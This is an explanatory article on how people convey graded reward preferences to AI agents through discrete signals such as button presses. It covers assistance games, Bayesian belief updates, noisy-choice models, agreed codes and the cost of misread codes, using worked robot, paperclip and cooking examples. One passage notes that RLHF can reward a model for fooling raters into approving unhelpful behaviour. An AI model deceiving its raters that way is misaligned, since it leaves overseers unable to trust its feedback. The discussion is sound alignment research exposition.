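# Communicating human reward preferences to AI systems through discrete signals

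## What does it mean to convey preferences by signals?

A cleaning robot can clean a room quickly and loudly or slowly and quietly. It has no record of how much its owner minds noise, and the owner can tell it only by pressing a green button or a red one. The same problem arises whenever a person has detailed, graded preferences and wants an AI system (the agent) to act on them, but can communicate them only through a finite set of signals, such as button presses, ratings, or a choice among a few actions.

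The question in its present form comes from research on robots and AI safety. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person and a robot as two players in a game with a shared reward. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a person who uses actions only to encode a reward function, for example by walking to agreed squares of a maze.

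### Reward functions and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, higher where the person likes it better. For the robot, let θ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the owner puts on quiet. The slow run earns θ and the fast run earns 1 − θ. An owner with θ = 0.8 gets 0.8 from a slow run and 0.2 from a fast one, and an owner with θ = 0.2 gets the reverse. θ is the reward parameter, which picks out one person's reward function from a known family. It need not be a single number. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) let θ be the block-by-block plan of a house that a player wants to build in the video game Minecraft, which gives more than 10^400 possible values.

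The agent cannot observe θ, so it holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values. Its belief before any signal is the prior. Suppose 70% of owners have θ = 0.2, 30% have θ = 0.8, and the robot uses these figures as its prior. A fast run then has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, against 0.38 for a slow one. The robot therefore runs fast, and the owner then presses red.

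What the robot should conclude depends on who presses red, and when. Say that owners with θ = 0.8 press it after a loud run nine times in ten, and owners with θ = 0.2 twice in ten (a missed crumb, a slipped finger). Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the signal under that value of θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

- θ = 0.8: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which becomes 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66
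- θ = 0.2: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which becomes 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 0.34

The slow run now has the higher expected reward, about 0.60, so the robot switches to it. A green press would have lowered the probability of θ = 0.8 from 0.30 to 0.05.

A prior that omits the true reward function is much worse than one with somewhat wrong probabilities, which does limited harm because further presses correct it. If this owner's real complaint is that the robot frightens the cat, no number of presses will teach the robot this, because none of the reward functions it considers includes the cat. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell traced many alignment failures to missing features like this. His example was Facebook, which measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

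### The assistance game

An assistance game puts the person and the agent into one mathematical object. In the 2016 definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues it has these parts:

- a set of states, such as where the robot is and where the dirt is;
- two sets of actions, one for the person (press green, press red, do nothing) and one for the agent (run fast, run slowly);
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
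- a set of possible reward parameters, from which chance draws the true θ, and only the person sees it;
- one reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the agent's action and θ, and which pays both players the same amount;
- a prior over starting states and θ, known to both players, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is the simplest form, with one person, one agent and a θ that stays fixed.

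The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, though nothing in the list instructs them to do so. An owner with θ = 0.8 gets 0.2 per clean for as long as the robot follows its prior. Pressing red is a small nuisance today, but if it switches the robot to slow runs, the owner gets an extra 0.6 at every later clean. An agent acting on the prior earns 0.62 on average, while one that knew θ would earn 0.8 with any owner. The gap of 0.18 is the agent's expected regret. With the error rates above, reading a single press raises the average to about 0.70, so the agent benefits from paying attention to the button.

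A green press also gives the agent no reward in itself. An agent in an assistance game is rewarded according to θ, whatever the person presses, so it gains nothing by extracting approval that the person would not give if better informed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots, developers instead train a model towards responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behaviour, so this training can reward deception.

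The definition assumes that the person knows θ, which is often false. For example, people frequently have to taste durian before they know whether they like it. The example comes from Lawrence Chan, who worked on a version of the game in which the person is still learning θ. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), Chan judged that assistance games never gained much traction, mainly because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. The Minecraft results weaken this judgment a little, since earlier experiments had fewer than twenty possible goals. With a simulated player, the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, while the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. It also saved real players work. But a building game with an exact scoring rule is still very different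 from general assistance, and Chan's judgment about practice seems right so far.

A simpler version of the assistance game, without a changing state of the world, is often enough for studying signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. In each round, the person sees their preferences, θ, and takes one of finitely many actions. The agent sees the action but not θ, and responds. The person's strategy is a table that assigns an action to each possible preference, and the agent's strategy is a table that assigns a response to each action. The person is therefore an encoder and the agent a decoder. Even small tables allow many combinations. With ten possible preferences, three actions and three responses, there are 3^13, or about 1.6 million, pairs of strategies. The paper includes a proof that, unless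 a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty is false, no efficient learning method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

### Bits and mutual information

How much does a press tell the agent? Suppose now that θ is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each equally likely. Two even yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of the four, so the agent's uncertainty is two bits. The general measure is entropy:

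H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

Four values with probability 0.25 each have an entropy of exactly 2 bits. If one value has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, because the agent can already guess the value fairly well.

Mutual information is the average drop in entropy that a signal brings about:

I(θ; signal) = H(θ) − H(θ | signal)

If the owner presses green when θ is 0.2 or 0.4 and red when it is 0.6 or 0.8, either press leaves two equally likely values. The agent's uncertainty falls from two bits to one, so the press conveys one bit. With four buttons, one for each value, a press would convey both bits. One press on a panel of k buttons can never convey more than log₂ k bits, whatever code the owner and agent use, and mistaken presses reduce the amount further. If the owner hits the wrong one of two buttons one time in ten, each press conveys only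 about 0.53 bits. The loss is larger than the error rate suggests because the agent cannot tell which presses were mistakes.

### A model of noisy choice

The update for the cleaning robot relied on two invented figures, nine in ten and two in ten. An agent needs some rule that produces such figures for any θ, and the usual one is the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" model, in which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to almost every kind of feedback. They treat the person as choosing an option c from a set C, where each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. The probability of the choice is

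P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′; θ))

The sum runs over all options c′ in C, r is the reward of the behaviour that an option stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, or is split evenly among the options that tie for best.

In this scheme a person who presses a punishment button prefers the behaviour they had expected to the one they got. Take an owner who expected a quiet run and got a loud one. With θ = 0.8 the two rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, and with θ = 0.2 they swap. Starting from the prior of 0.30, a red press has these effects:

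| β | Chance of red if θ = 0.8 | Chance of red if θ = 0.2 | Belief in θ = 0.8 after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The press is the same in every row, but what the agent learns from it depends on the β that the designer chose. A higher β is not always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable, and varied how close to optimal the robot expected the steering to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting, because a robot learns nothing from steering it expects to be random, and if it expects perfect steering, it cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that would have produced the same path.

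Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. Psychologists and economists use it widely. The formula is still an assumption about people, but some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Chan notes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, an observer can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of a preference, as a bias unrelated to preference, or as a mixture of the two.

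### Acts, conventions and codes

Signals differ in how closely they are tied to their meaning. The tie is loosest when a person does something for its own sake and the agent interprets it. An owner who always waits until the baby is awake before starting the robot reveals a preference about noise without sending a message. Inferring a reward function from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In Minecraft, an assistant built a wall too high, and when the player broke one of the surplus blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. Hadfield-Menell regards behaviour as a robust channel because people do roughly what they want, and their mistakes give some idea of how far wrong the agent can go.

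Its weakness is that one act can serve two goals equally well. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, starting from a stack of two. One shape needs its next block at the side, while the other needs a block at the side and a block on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. If the robot treats this move only as efficient work, and initially gave the correct shape probability b, it now gives that shape a probability of at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.25, the probability rises to 0.40, the robot completes the wrong shape, and no other move by the person would have prevented it.

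Suppose instead that the robot expects the person to choose moves for their effect on its belief. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, because that move fits only that shape. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step. It depends on the person choosing moves this way, and earlier critics doubted that an agent can count on that.

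A thumbs-up or a star rating gets its meaning from convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), most philosophical accounts agree that conventions are "up to us", meaning that other arrangements would have served equally well and that people can settle on one without meeting to agree on it. Chatbot users never formally agreed on what a thumbs-up means, but they understand it without training. But the convention establishes little beyond whether the response was good or bad. It doesn't specify what the person is comparing the response with or how much they prefer it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that approval of a single output tends not to reflect its later effects.

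In an arbitrary code, a signal gets its meaning only from an agreement between the person and the agent. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of such codes in 1969. In his model, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal that has no prior meaning, a receiver acts on it, and both gain if the act suits the state. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues class these signalling games as a special case of assistance games. With four values of θ and four buttons, there are 24 perfect codes, and nothing in the game favours one over another. The pair can also get stuck with no code at all. If the person presses the same button every time and the agent ignores it, neither gains by changing alone. Hadfield-Menell calls a matched pair of encoding and decoding rules a communication equilibrium. He thinks such codes can convey far more than ordinary behaviour does, but that they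 are brittle.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a code of this kind. Before play starts, the person and the agent share a random string of actions and a codebook that lists every possible strategy for the agent. When the person wants a new strategy, they play the string to announce a message and then use further actions to spell out the strategy's codebook entry. If each side has four actions, there are 256 strategies, and a sequence of four actions can identify any of them. The string is long enough that the chance of it appearing by accident over T rounds is at most 1/T. The codebook slows the growth of the guaranteed limit on the pair's total shortfall, measured against the 63% benchmark, from roughly T^(3/4) to the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is the difference between 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Whether a pair can achieve the slower growth without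 agreeing on a code beforehand is an open question.

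## How much can a choice among three actions tell the agent?

Without a codebook, a person often has to signal through work that has value of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example that can be solved by hand. A person and an agent make office supplies. The person goes first and has time to make only two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The agent watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person knows θ, while the agent starts out believing that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

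The person chooses among (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0), where the first number in each pair counts paperclips, and the agent then chooses among (0,90), (50,50) and (90,0). The person's items are worth at most 2 and the agent's up to 90, so the person's choice matters mainly for what the agent infers from it.

### Why the agent acts on the mean

After the person's move the agent learns nothing more. It has to choose a batch using its current belief, and the expected reward of p paperclips and s staples is

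E[θp + (1 − θ)s] = mp + (1 − m)s

where m is the mean of θ under that belief. The rest of the distribution drops out because the reward is a straight line in θ. Ninety staples have an expected reward of 90(1 − m), ninety paperclips have 90m, and fifty of each always bring 50. The agent should therefore make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

Theorem 2 in the 2016 paper is the general version of this result for apprenticeship games, in which the agent first learns and then acts alone. In the second phase, the agent does best by acting as if the mean reward function under its belief were the true one.

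An agent that is certain θ is 0.5 makes 50 of each, and so does an agent that gives even odds to θ = 0 and θ = 1. Only the second could gain from more information, because a person at either extreme would get 90 from the right batch, 40 more than from 50 of each. The mean is enough for choosing a batch, but an agent that could still ask a question would need the whole belief to decide whether to ask it.

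### Giving up two cents to gain four dollars

Suppose the person ignores the agent and makes whatever they value most. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three choices tie, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign (1,1) to that value. An agent that expects this behaviour takes (0,2) to mean that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it answers (2,0) with 90 paperclips and (1,1) with 50 of each. But hardly anyone has a θ of exactly 0.5, so people almost never send the third signal, (1,1).

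A person who anticipates these responses is really choosing among three totals:

| Person makes | Agent makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | (0,90) | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| (1,1) | (50,50) | 51 | 51.00 |
| (2,0) | (90,0) | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), so when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. It is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Anyone whose θ is between those limits should make one of each. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell gives the example of θ = 0.49, with values in dollars. Two staples are worth $1.02 to this person immediately and one of each only $1.00, but making one of each raises the total from $46.92 to $51.00.

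Under the new rule, the agent should now take (0,2) to imply a mean θ of about 0.22, (1,1) a mean of 0.5 and (2,0) a mean of about 0.78. The best batch for each move is the same as before, so neither side gains by changing its strategy, and the pair is in a communication equilibrium. The agent originally took (1,1) to mean that θ was exactly 0.5, which was wrong for a person at 0.49 but still led to the right batch.

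Averaged over all values of θ, the gain is small. The pair earns 69.00 if the person ignores the agent and 69.27 in the equilibrium. Only about 11% of people change what they make, and they gain 2.5 on average.

### What if the signal is free?

If the person pressed a button instead of making two items, the reward would come only from what the agent makes. With no buttons, the agent's mean estimate of θ is 0.5 and it earns 50. With two buttons, one for θ below 0.5 and one for θ above, the mean estimates are 0.25 and 0.75, and the expected reward is 90 × 0.75 = 67.5.

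A third button is best used for people whose θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, the points at which the agent's best batch changes. The two outer groups make up eight ninths of people and get 70 on average from 90 units of the item they prefer. The middle ninth gets 50. The overall average is 67.78. An agent that knew θ exactly would earn the same average, because it would make the same batch for each person.

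| What the person can convey | Bits per signal | Agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50.00 |
| Two signals, divided at 1/2 | 1.00 | 67.50 |
| Three signals, divided at 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.58 | 66.67 |
| Three signals, divided at 4/9 and 5/9 | 1.39 | 67.78 |
| The exact value of θ | no limit | 67.78 |

In the third row, dividing people into equal thirds conveys as many bits as three signals can, yet it earns less than a single even yes-or-no answer because it divides people in the wrong places. For example, people at θ = 0.4 would get 54 from 90 staples, but the equal division puts them in the middle group, where they get 50.

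So signals need only separate preferences that call for different acts. People at θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.3 have different tastes, but both want 90 staples, so the agent loses nothing by confusing them. Coarse signals therefore look less limiting than the number of possible reward functions would suggest. But choosing which preferences to separate requires knowing in advance what the agent will be able to do. If it later gets a machine that makes 80 staples and 30 paperclips, the person at 0.3 would prefer that batch (65 against 63), while the person at 0.1 would still prefer 90 staples (81 against 75). The agent would then need to distinguish the two people, which the old three-button code doesn't allow. Reward functions with many parameters can also call for far more than three different acts.

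The same distinction between information and usefulness matters for chatbots that have to decide whether to ask a clarifying question. A common method picks the question that removes the most uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead values a question by how much the answer should improve the assistant's next action, minus the effort the user spends reading and answering it. In household planning tests with simulated users whose preferences the assistant had to discover, this method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often estimated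 no advantage from asking first. The simulated users were language models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to people, but the methods rank as the paperclip game would lead one to expect.

### Acting as if nobody were watching

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person does the task as well as possible for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell, talking to Filan (2021) on AXRP, gave the example of someone's morning routine. A robot that simply adopted the reward function it inferred would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. Designers can easily fix this by having the robot make coffee for the person instead. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person does not know the robot is watching. The robot would then treat even a spoken request only as an example of how the person would like it to talk.

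Theorem 3 in the 2016 paper shows that this assumption can undermine itself. Write πᴱ for the strategy of a person who acts as if unobserved, and br(π) for the best response to a strategy π. There are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

The agent first assumes that the person acts like an expert who is not being observed, and it adopts the best response to that behavior. The person then adopts the best response to the agent, which can mean acting differently from such an expert. The paperclip game proves this, since the person at 0.49 does better by making one paperclip and one staple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the agent's assumption on purpose.

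The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in the paperclip game the average improvement was less than half a percent. The 2016 paper therefore includes an experiment in which teaching could matter more. It used a grid where the reward of each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each of which peaked at a known centre and fell off with distance. θ was the list of weights, each between −1 and 1. A simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the map for the first half of the time. The robot then inferred the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, started again from a random position and steered itself.

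The simulated person used one of two strategies. The expert maximised reward during its own turn, which in the paper's illustration meant heading directly for the best area and staying there. The robot learned where that area was and little else. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much reward the person will give up to be understood. In the illustration, this path visited both high-reward areas.

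Each strategy was tested on the same 500 random reward parameters in each condition. Instructive demonstrations cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. They also did better on the two other measures, which compared the inferred reward function with the true one. But with 10 features, the distance between the inferred and true rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot's estimate was still poor, even though the robot lost about three quarters less reward. As with the paperclips, the estimate seems to have improved mainly where it affected what the robot did.

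These effects are large, but the conditions were favourable. The instructive demonstrator was a program that had access to the robot's inference method and planned its path accordingly, whereas a person would have to guess the method.

On the grid, the robot did best when it expected moderately reliable steering. In the paperclip game, only expecting too little reliability hurts performance. If the agent interprets the person's choice using the noisy-choice model with β below about 0.34, its mean estimate of θ stays above 4/9 even after it sees two staples, so it makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples regardless of what the person does. A very high β does no harm, because the three choices still correspond to three different ranges of θ.

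### From office supplies to cooking

In 2016, only very small games of this kind could be solved exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown how to turn the search for the best pair of strategies into a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and a table that lists what the person should do for each possible θ. The number of possible tables grows exponentially with the number of θ values. With three actions for the person and six values of θ, the coordinator must consider 3⁶ = 729 tables at every step for each action the robot might take.

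Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to avoid searching the tables. Because the person already knows θ and the robot's planned response to each action is available during planning, the algorithm can calculate the person's best action for each θ directly. Only the robot's actions remain to be searched. They proved that this shortcut never discards the best solution. It also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their chance of choosing an action depends on how valuable the action is to them.

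The main test was a cooking game in which θ was the recipe the person wanted. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. The largest game solved had around 10¹⁰ states.

The solutions include a kind of signalling that the paperclip game doesn't allow. Suppose the person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The person and the robot each prepare one unit at a time, and the robot starts with meat. Under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a person who wants soup may start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread. If the robot sees the person start with bread, the probability it assigns to the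 sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%.

In the assistance-game solution, a person who wants soup first prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich first does nothing. Waiting would be a poor choice for someone making a sandwich alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the person doesn't want soup. The sandwich needs only three units, so two cooks can still finish it in two rounds. Across games with different numbers of recipes, pairs that played this way always made the right dish, while pairs that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

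Most of the benefit seems to come from the person. Malik and colleagues also mixed the strategies, with three ingredients and four recipes, and averaged over robots with different expectations:

| Simulated person | Right dish, no mistakes | Right dish, noisy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches through their choices | 94% | 91% |
| Acts as if alone | 70% | 41% |

A robot that expected a person to act alone and without mistakes still made the right dish every time when the person was instead teaching it without mistakes. This is reassuring for people who can't be sure what model of human behaviour a robot uses, at least in a kitchen this small. It doesn't show that a mismatch between the robot's model and the person's behaviour is always harmless, and misreading an arbitrary code can do much more damage.

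It is less clear whether real people teach this way. In a pilot study, 12 participants cooked with both kinds of robot, and the researchers told them which one expected to be taught. Across all games, the robot that expected teaching had a marginal advantage (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes, the hardest version, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. Many participants said they behaved much the same with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible. This is encouraging but weak evidence about how people in general would behave, because 10 of the 12 had technical backgrounds and each game lasted two rounds.

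Both the grid and the kitchen are now small by the field's standards. In later work, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed that one step can reveal the goal in some games, and these games take about as much computation to solve as they would if the robot already knew the goal. Each goal in these games must have its own signal, and sending it must not reduce the person's reward. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because each action covers a range of θ and a person with θ = 0.49 gives up two cents to signal. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network for their far larger Minecraft game instead of solving it exactly.

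Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that neither Malik's solver nor the Minecraft one can handle goals expressed in ordinary language. In their assistant, a language model proposes a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The assistant then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, works out what it would do next, and compares that with acting immediately. Because it looks only one exchange ahead, it lacks the guarantee of an optimal solution that Malik and colleagues had for their much smaller games.

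## Can an agreed code carry a whole reward function, and what if it is misread?

In the paperclip game, a person at θ = 0.49 gave up two cents to send a signal. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell considered how much a person could convey without giving anything up. A robot watches a person move around a maze where some squares are good and others bad, and later acts in a similar maze. The person doesn't care what happens during training. They could solve the maze as well as they can and let the robot learn from that, or they could ignore the maze and use their moves to spell out a reward function.

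### Spelling out a reward function

In one version of the code, the person and the robot agree on a list of possible rewards and assign one to each square of the maze. The person then walks to the square that stands for the right reward, and can send more information with each further run. Even a maze with three squares is enough to spell out any number over a series of runs, because the person can start each run in the middle and go left, stay or go right.

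Suppose the robot will clean three rooms, and its owner gives each room a priority of 0, 1 or 2. The two of them can build a code in three steps:

1. List the candidate reward functions. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
2. Number them from 0 to 26 in an order that both know.
3. Send the number in base three, with left for 0, stay for 1 and right for 2.

If an owner gives the kitchen priority 2, the hall 0 and the bedroom 1, the reward function's number is 2 × 9 + 0 × 3 + 1 = 19, and the owner sends right, left, stay. The robot reverses the steps to recover the priorities.

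Message length grows slowly with the number of possible reward functions, because n moves can distinguish 3ⁿ of them. Ten weights with 100 levels each give 10²⁰ reward functions, and 42 moves can identify any one. The 10^400 house plans in the Minecraft game would take 839 moves. But most of those plans are heaps of blocks that nobody would want, and this numbering gives them codewords as long as those for plausible houses.

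A better code gives short codewords to likely reward functions. Hadfield-Menell named Huffman coding, a standard method of data compression, as the limit on what a person could convey this way. Take the four noise preferences from the cleaning example, and let θ = 0.2 have probability 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. Huffman's method repeatedly merges the two least likely entries. Here it merges 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.2, then 0.2 and the remaining 0.1 into 0.3, and finally 0.3 and 0.7 into 1. Each merge is a fork with a left branch and a right branch, and the path from the last merge back to a value of θ is its codeword:

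| θ | Probability | Codeword | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | left | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | right, left | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | right, right, left | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | right, right, right | 3 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so the robot always knows when a message is complete. The average length is 1.5 moves, against 2 for a code that gives every value two moves. The average cannot fall below the entropy of the prior, which is 1.36 bits. But the saving depends on the prior. If the four values were equally likely, this code would need 2.25 moves on average. The person and the robot must also use the same prior to build the code. If the person thinks θ = 0.8 is the most likely value and assigns it the single left move, the robot will take that move to mean 0.2.

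Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also noticed that an efficient solution to an assistance game might be for the person to transmit the reward parameters, after which the agent could use ordinary reinforcement learning. They saw this as a sign that the game leaves out something important. A person who could observe their own reward function could give it to the agent directly, but people are usually unaware of many of their preferences. An owner can say that last night's clean was too loud without being able to report that θ is 0.8. Hadfield-Menell made the related point that a full specification has to cover every situation the system could meet, and nobody can think of them all. A free code therefore removes the limit on how much a person can send, but not the limits on what they know about their own preferences or can foresee.

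### When the agent reads the code backwards

Two free buttons, one for θ below 0.5 and one for θ above, raise the agent's expected reward in the paperclip game from 50 to 67.5. If the agent swaps their meanings, people below 0.5, whose mean θ is 0.25, get 90 paperclips, worth 90 × 0.25 = 22.5 to them on average. People above 0.5 get 90 staples, which are also worth 22.5 to them on average. Each person receives whichever of the three batches they value least.

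If the chance of a swap is q and the agent trusts the code, the expected reward is

67.5(1 − q) + 22.5q = 67.5 − 45q

Using the code gives a higher expected reward than the 50 from sending no signal only when q, the chance of a swapped reading, is below 7/18, or about 39%. The threshold is high because a wrong batch of office supplies does little damage. Compared with no signal, a correct reading gains 17.5 and a swapped one loses 27.5. If a swapped reading lost 1,000 instead, the code would help only when the chance of a swap was below about 1.7%.

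The main objection to communication equilibria is that the robot may misread the code. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that if the encoder and decoder don't match, there is no limit to how badly the robot can perform, and that for many codes a small change would make the robot minimise the person's reward. In the room-cleaning code, if the robot confuses left with right, it reads every priority of 2 as 0 and every 0 as 2.

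Someone also has to choose the code. Hadfield-Menell said that the person has turned a preference specification problem into a "preference specification specification problem", and may be no safer as a result. In the room example, there are 27! ways, or about 10²⁸, to match 27 messages to 27 reward functions. Picking out one reward function takes three moves, but picking out one of these codes would take 59, and those moves would need a code of their own. In practice, a designer can set the code once by printing labels on the buttons, which relies on a language that both sides already share.

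In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) tested whether pairs of learning programs could find a code through practice. In each round, a sender saw one of three states and sent one of three messages, and a receiver chose one of three actions. Both got the same reward, which depended only on the state and the action. When the two programs learned independently, they often settled on a poor code that used one message for two states. Bhatt and Buro suspect a vicious circle. The receiver tended to choose an action that was fairly good in both states and carried little risk, so the sender had little reason to tell the states apart. Without separate messages, the receiver had no reason to try anything else.

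They avoided this by changing how the sender chose its message m in state s:

m = argmax p(s | m)

The sender worked out what a receiver would infer from each message and chose the message that made the true state most probable. Pairs that used this rule found the best code in nearly every run, including in games with 32 states. In a harder game, where one player could see a treasure and the other could reach it, players learned to communicate well in 11 of 12 runs with the rule and 5 of 12 without it.

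These programs had hundreds or thousands of rounds in which mistakes had no consequences outside the game. A person teaching a household robot has far fewer such rounds. An agent that has to learn what feedback means also faces what Leike and colleagues call a bootstrapping problem, since it needs to understand some feedback before it can learn from any. They suggest starting with established forms of feedback, such as demonstrations and preference labels, and using these to teach the agent new ones.

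### A code that reports what the person has learned

The clearest test of the trade-off between information and robustness is a game in which the person doesn't yet know what they like. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) simulated a person and a robot choosing among four options over 50 rounds. Each option gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot decides which one to use. Only the person sees the reward.

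Under one rule, win-stay-lose-shift, the person suggests the same option again if it gave a reward and a random different one if it didn't. The rule is poor for someone acting alone, because they abandon even the best option after a single failure. But a robot that knows the rule can tell from each suggestion whether the previous round gave a reward, so it can choose as well as if it saw the rewards itself. With the robot's help, regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy for a person acting alone. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) concluded in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with assistance.

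A person could instead follow the opposite rule, shifting after a win and staying after a loss. This conveys the same information, and neither rule has an advantage in the game, because a suggestion has no effect until the robot acts on it. But a robot that expects the wrong rule will mistake failures for successes and seek out the worst options.

Hadfield-Menell also paired robots trained for one kind of person with people of another kind. The figures below show how much reward two of these robots added or removed, compared with leaving the person alone:

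| How the simulated person chooses | Robot expects win-stay-lose-shift | Robot expects mostly the best option so far |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 |
| Mostly the best option so far, sometimes a random one | −0.60 | +2.13 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.66 | +0.33 |
| Favours options that may still turn out well | −1.19 | +1.76 |
| Plans ahead almost perfectly | −0.28 | −1.09 |
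| Already knows the best option | +1.17 | +0.24 |

The robot that expects a code gives the largest benefit when the person uses that code, but it makes three of the other five kinds of people worse off. The robot that expects ordinary, sensible choices harms only the near-perfect planner, who had little to gain from any robot. None of these people used the opposite rule, so the table leaves out the worst mismatch.

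### Acts that have their own value

Win-stay-lose-shift and its opposite are no longer symmetric if the person's choices have real consequences. When the person and the robot take turns choosing options, someone who stays after a loss wastes rounds on options that fail, so the robot has good reason to expect win-stay-lose-shift.

The same is true of the paperclip game when the person makes real items. A reversed code, in which making two staples means "make 90 paperclips", is also a communication equilibrium. A person with θ = 0.8 who uses it gets a total reward of 72.4. With the natural code they get 73.6, because the two items they make first are also the kind they prefer. The difference is small, but it gives two players who have never met a reason to expect the same code.

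Interpreting ordinary acts can also work when the agent is wrong about the person's intentions. In the paperclip game, the agent's best reply to each move is the same whether the person is teaching it or ignoring it, so the agent loses nothing by guessing wrong. This fits Hadfield-Menell's view of ordinary behaviour as a robust channel.

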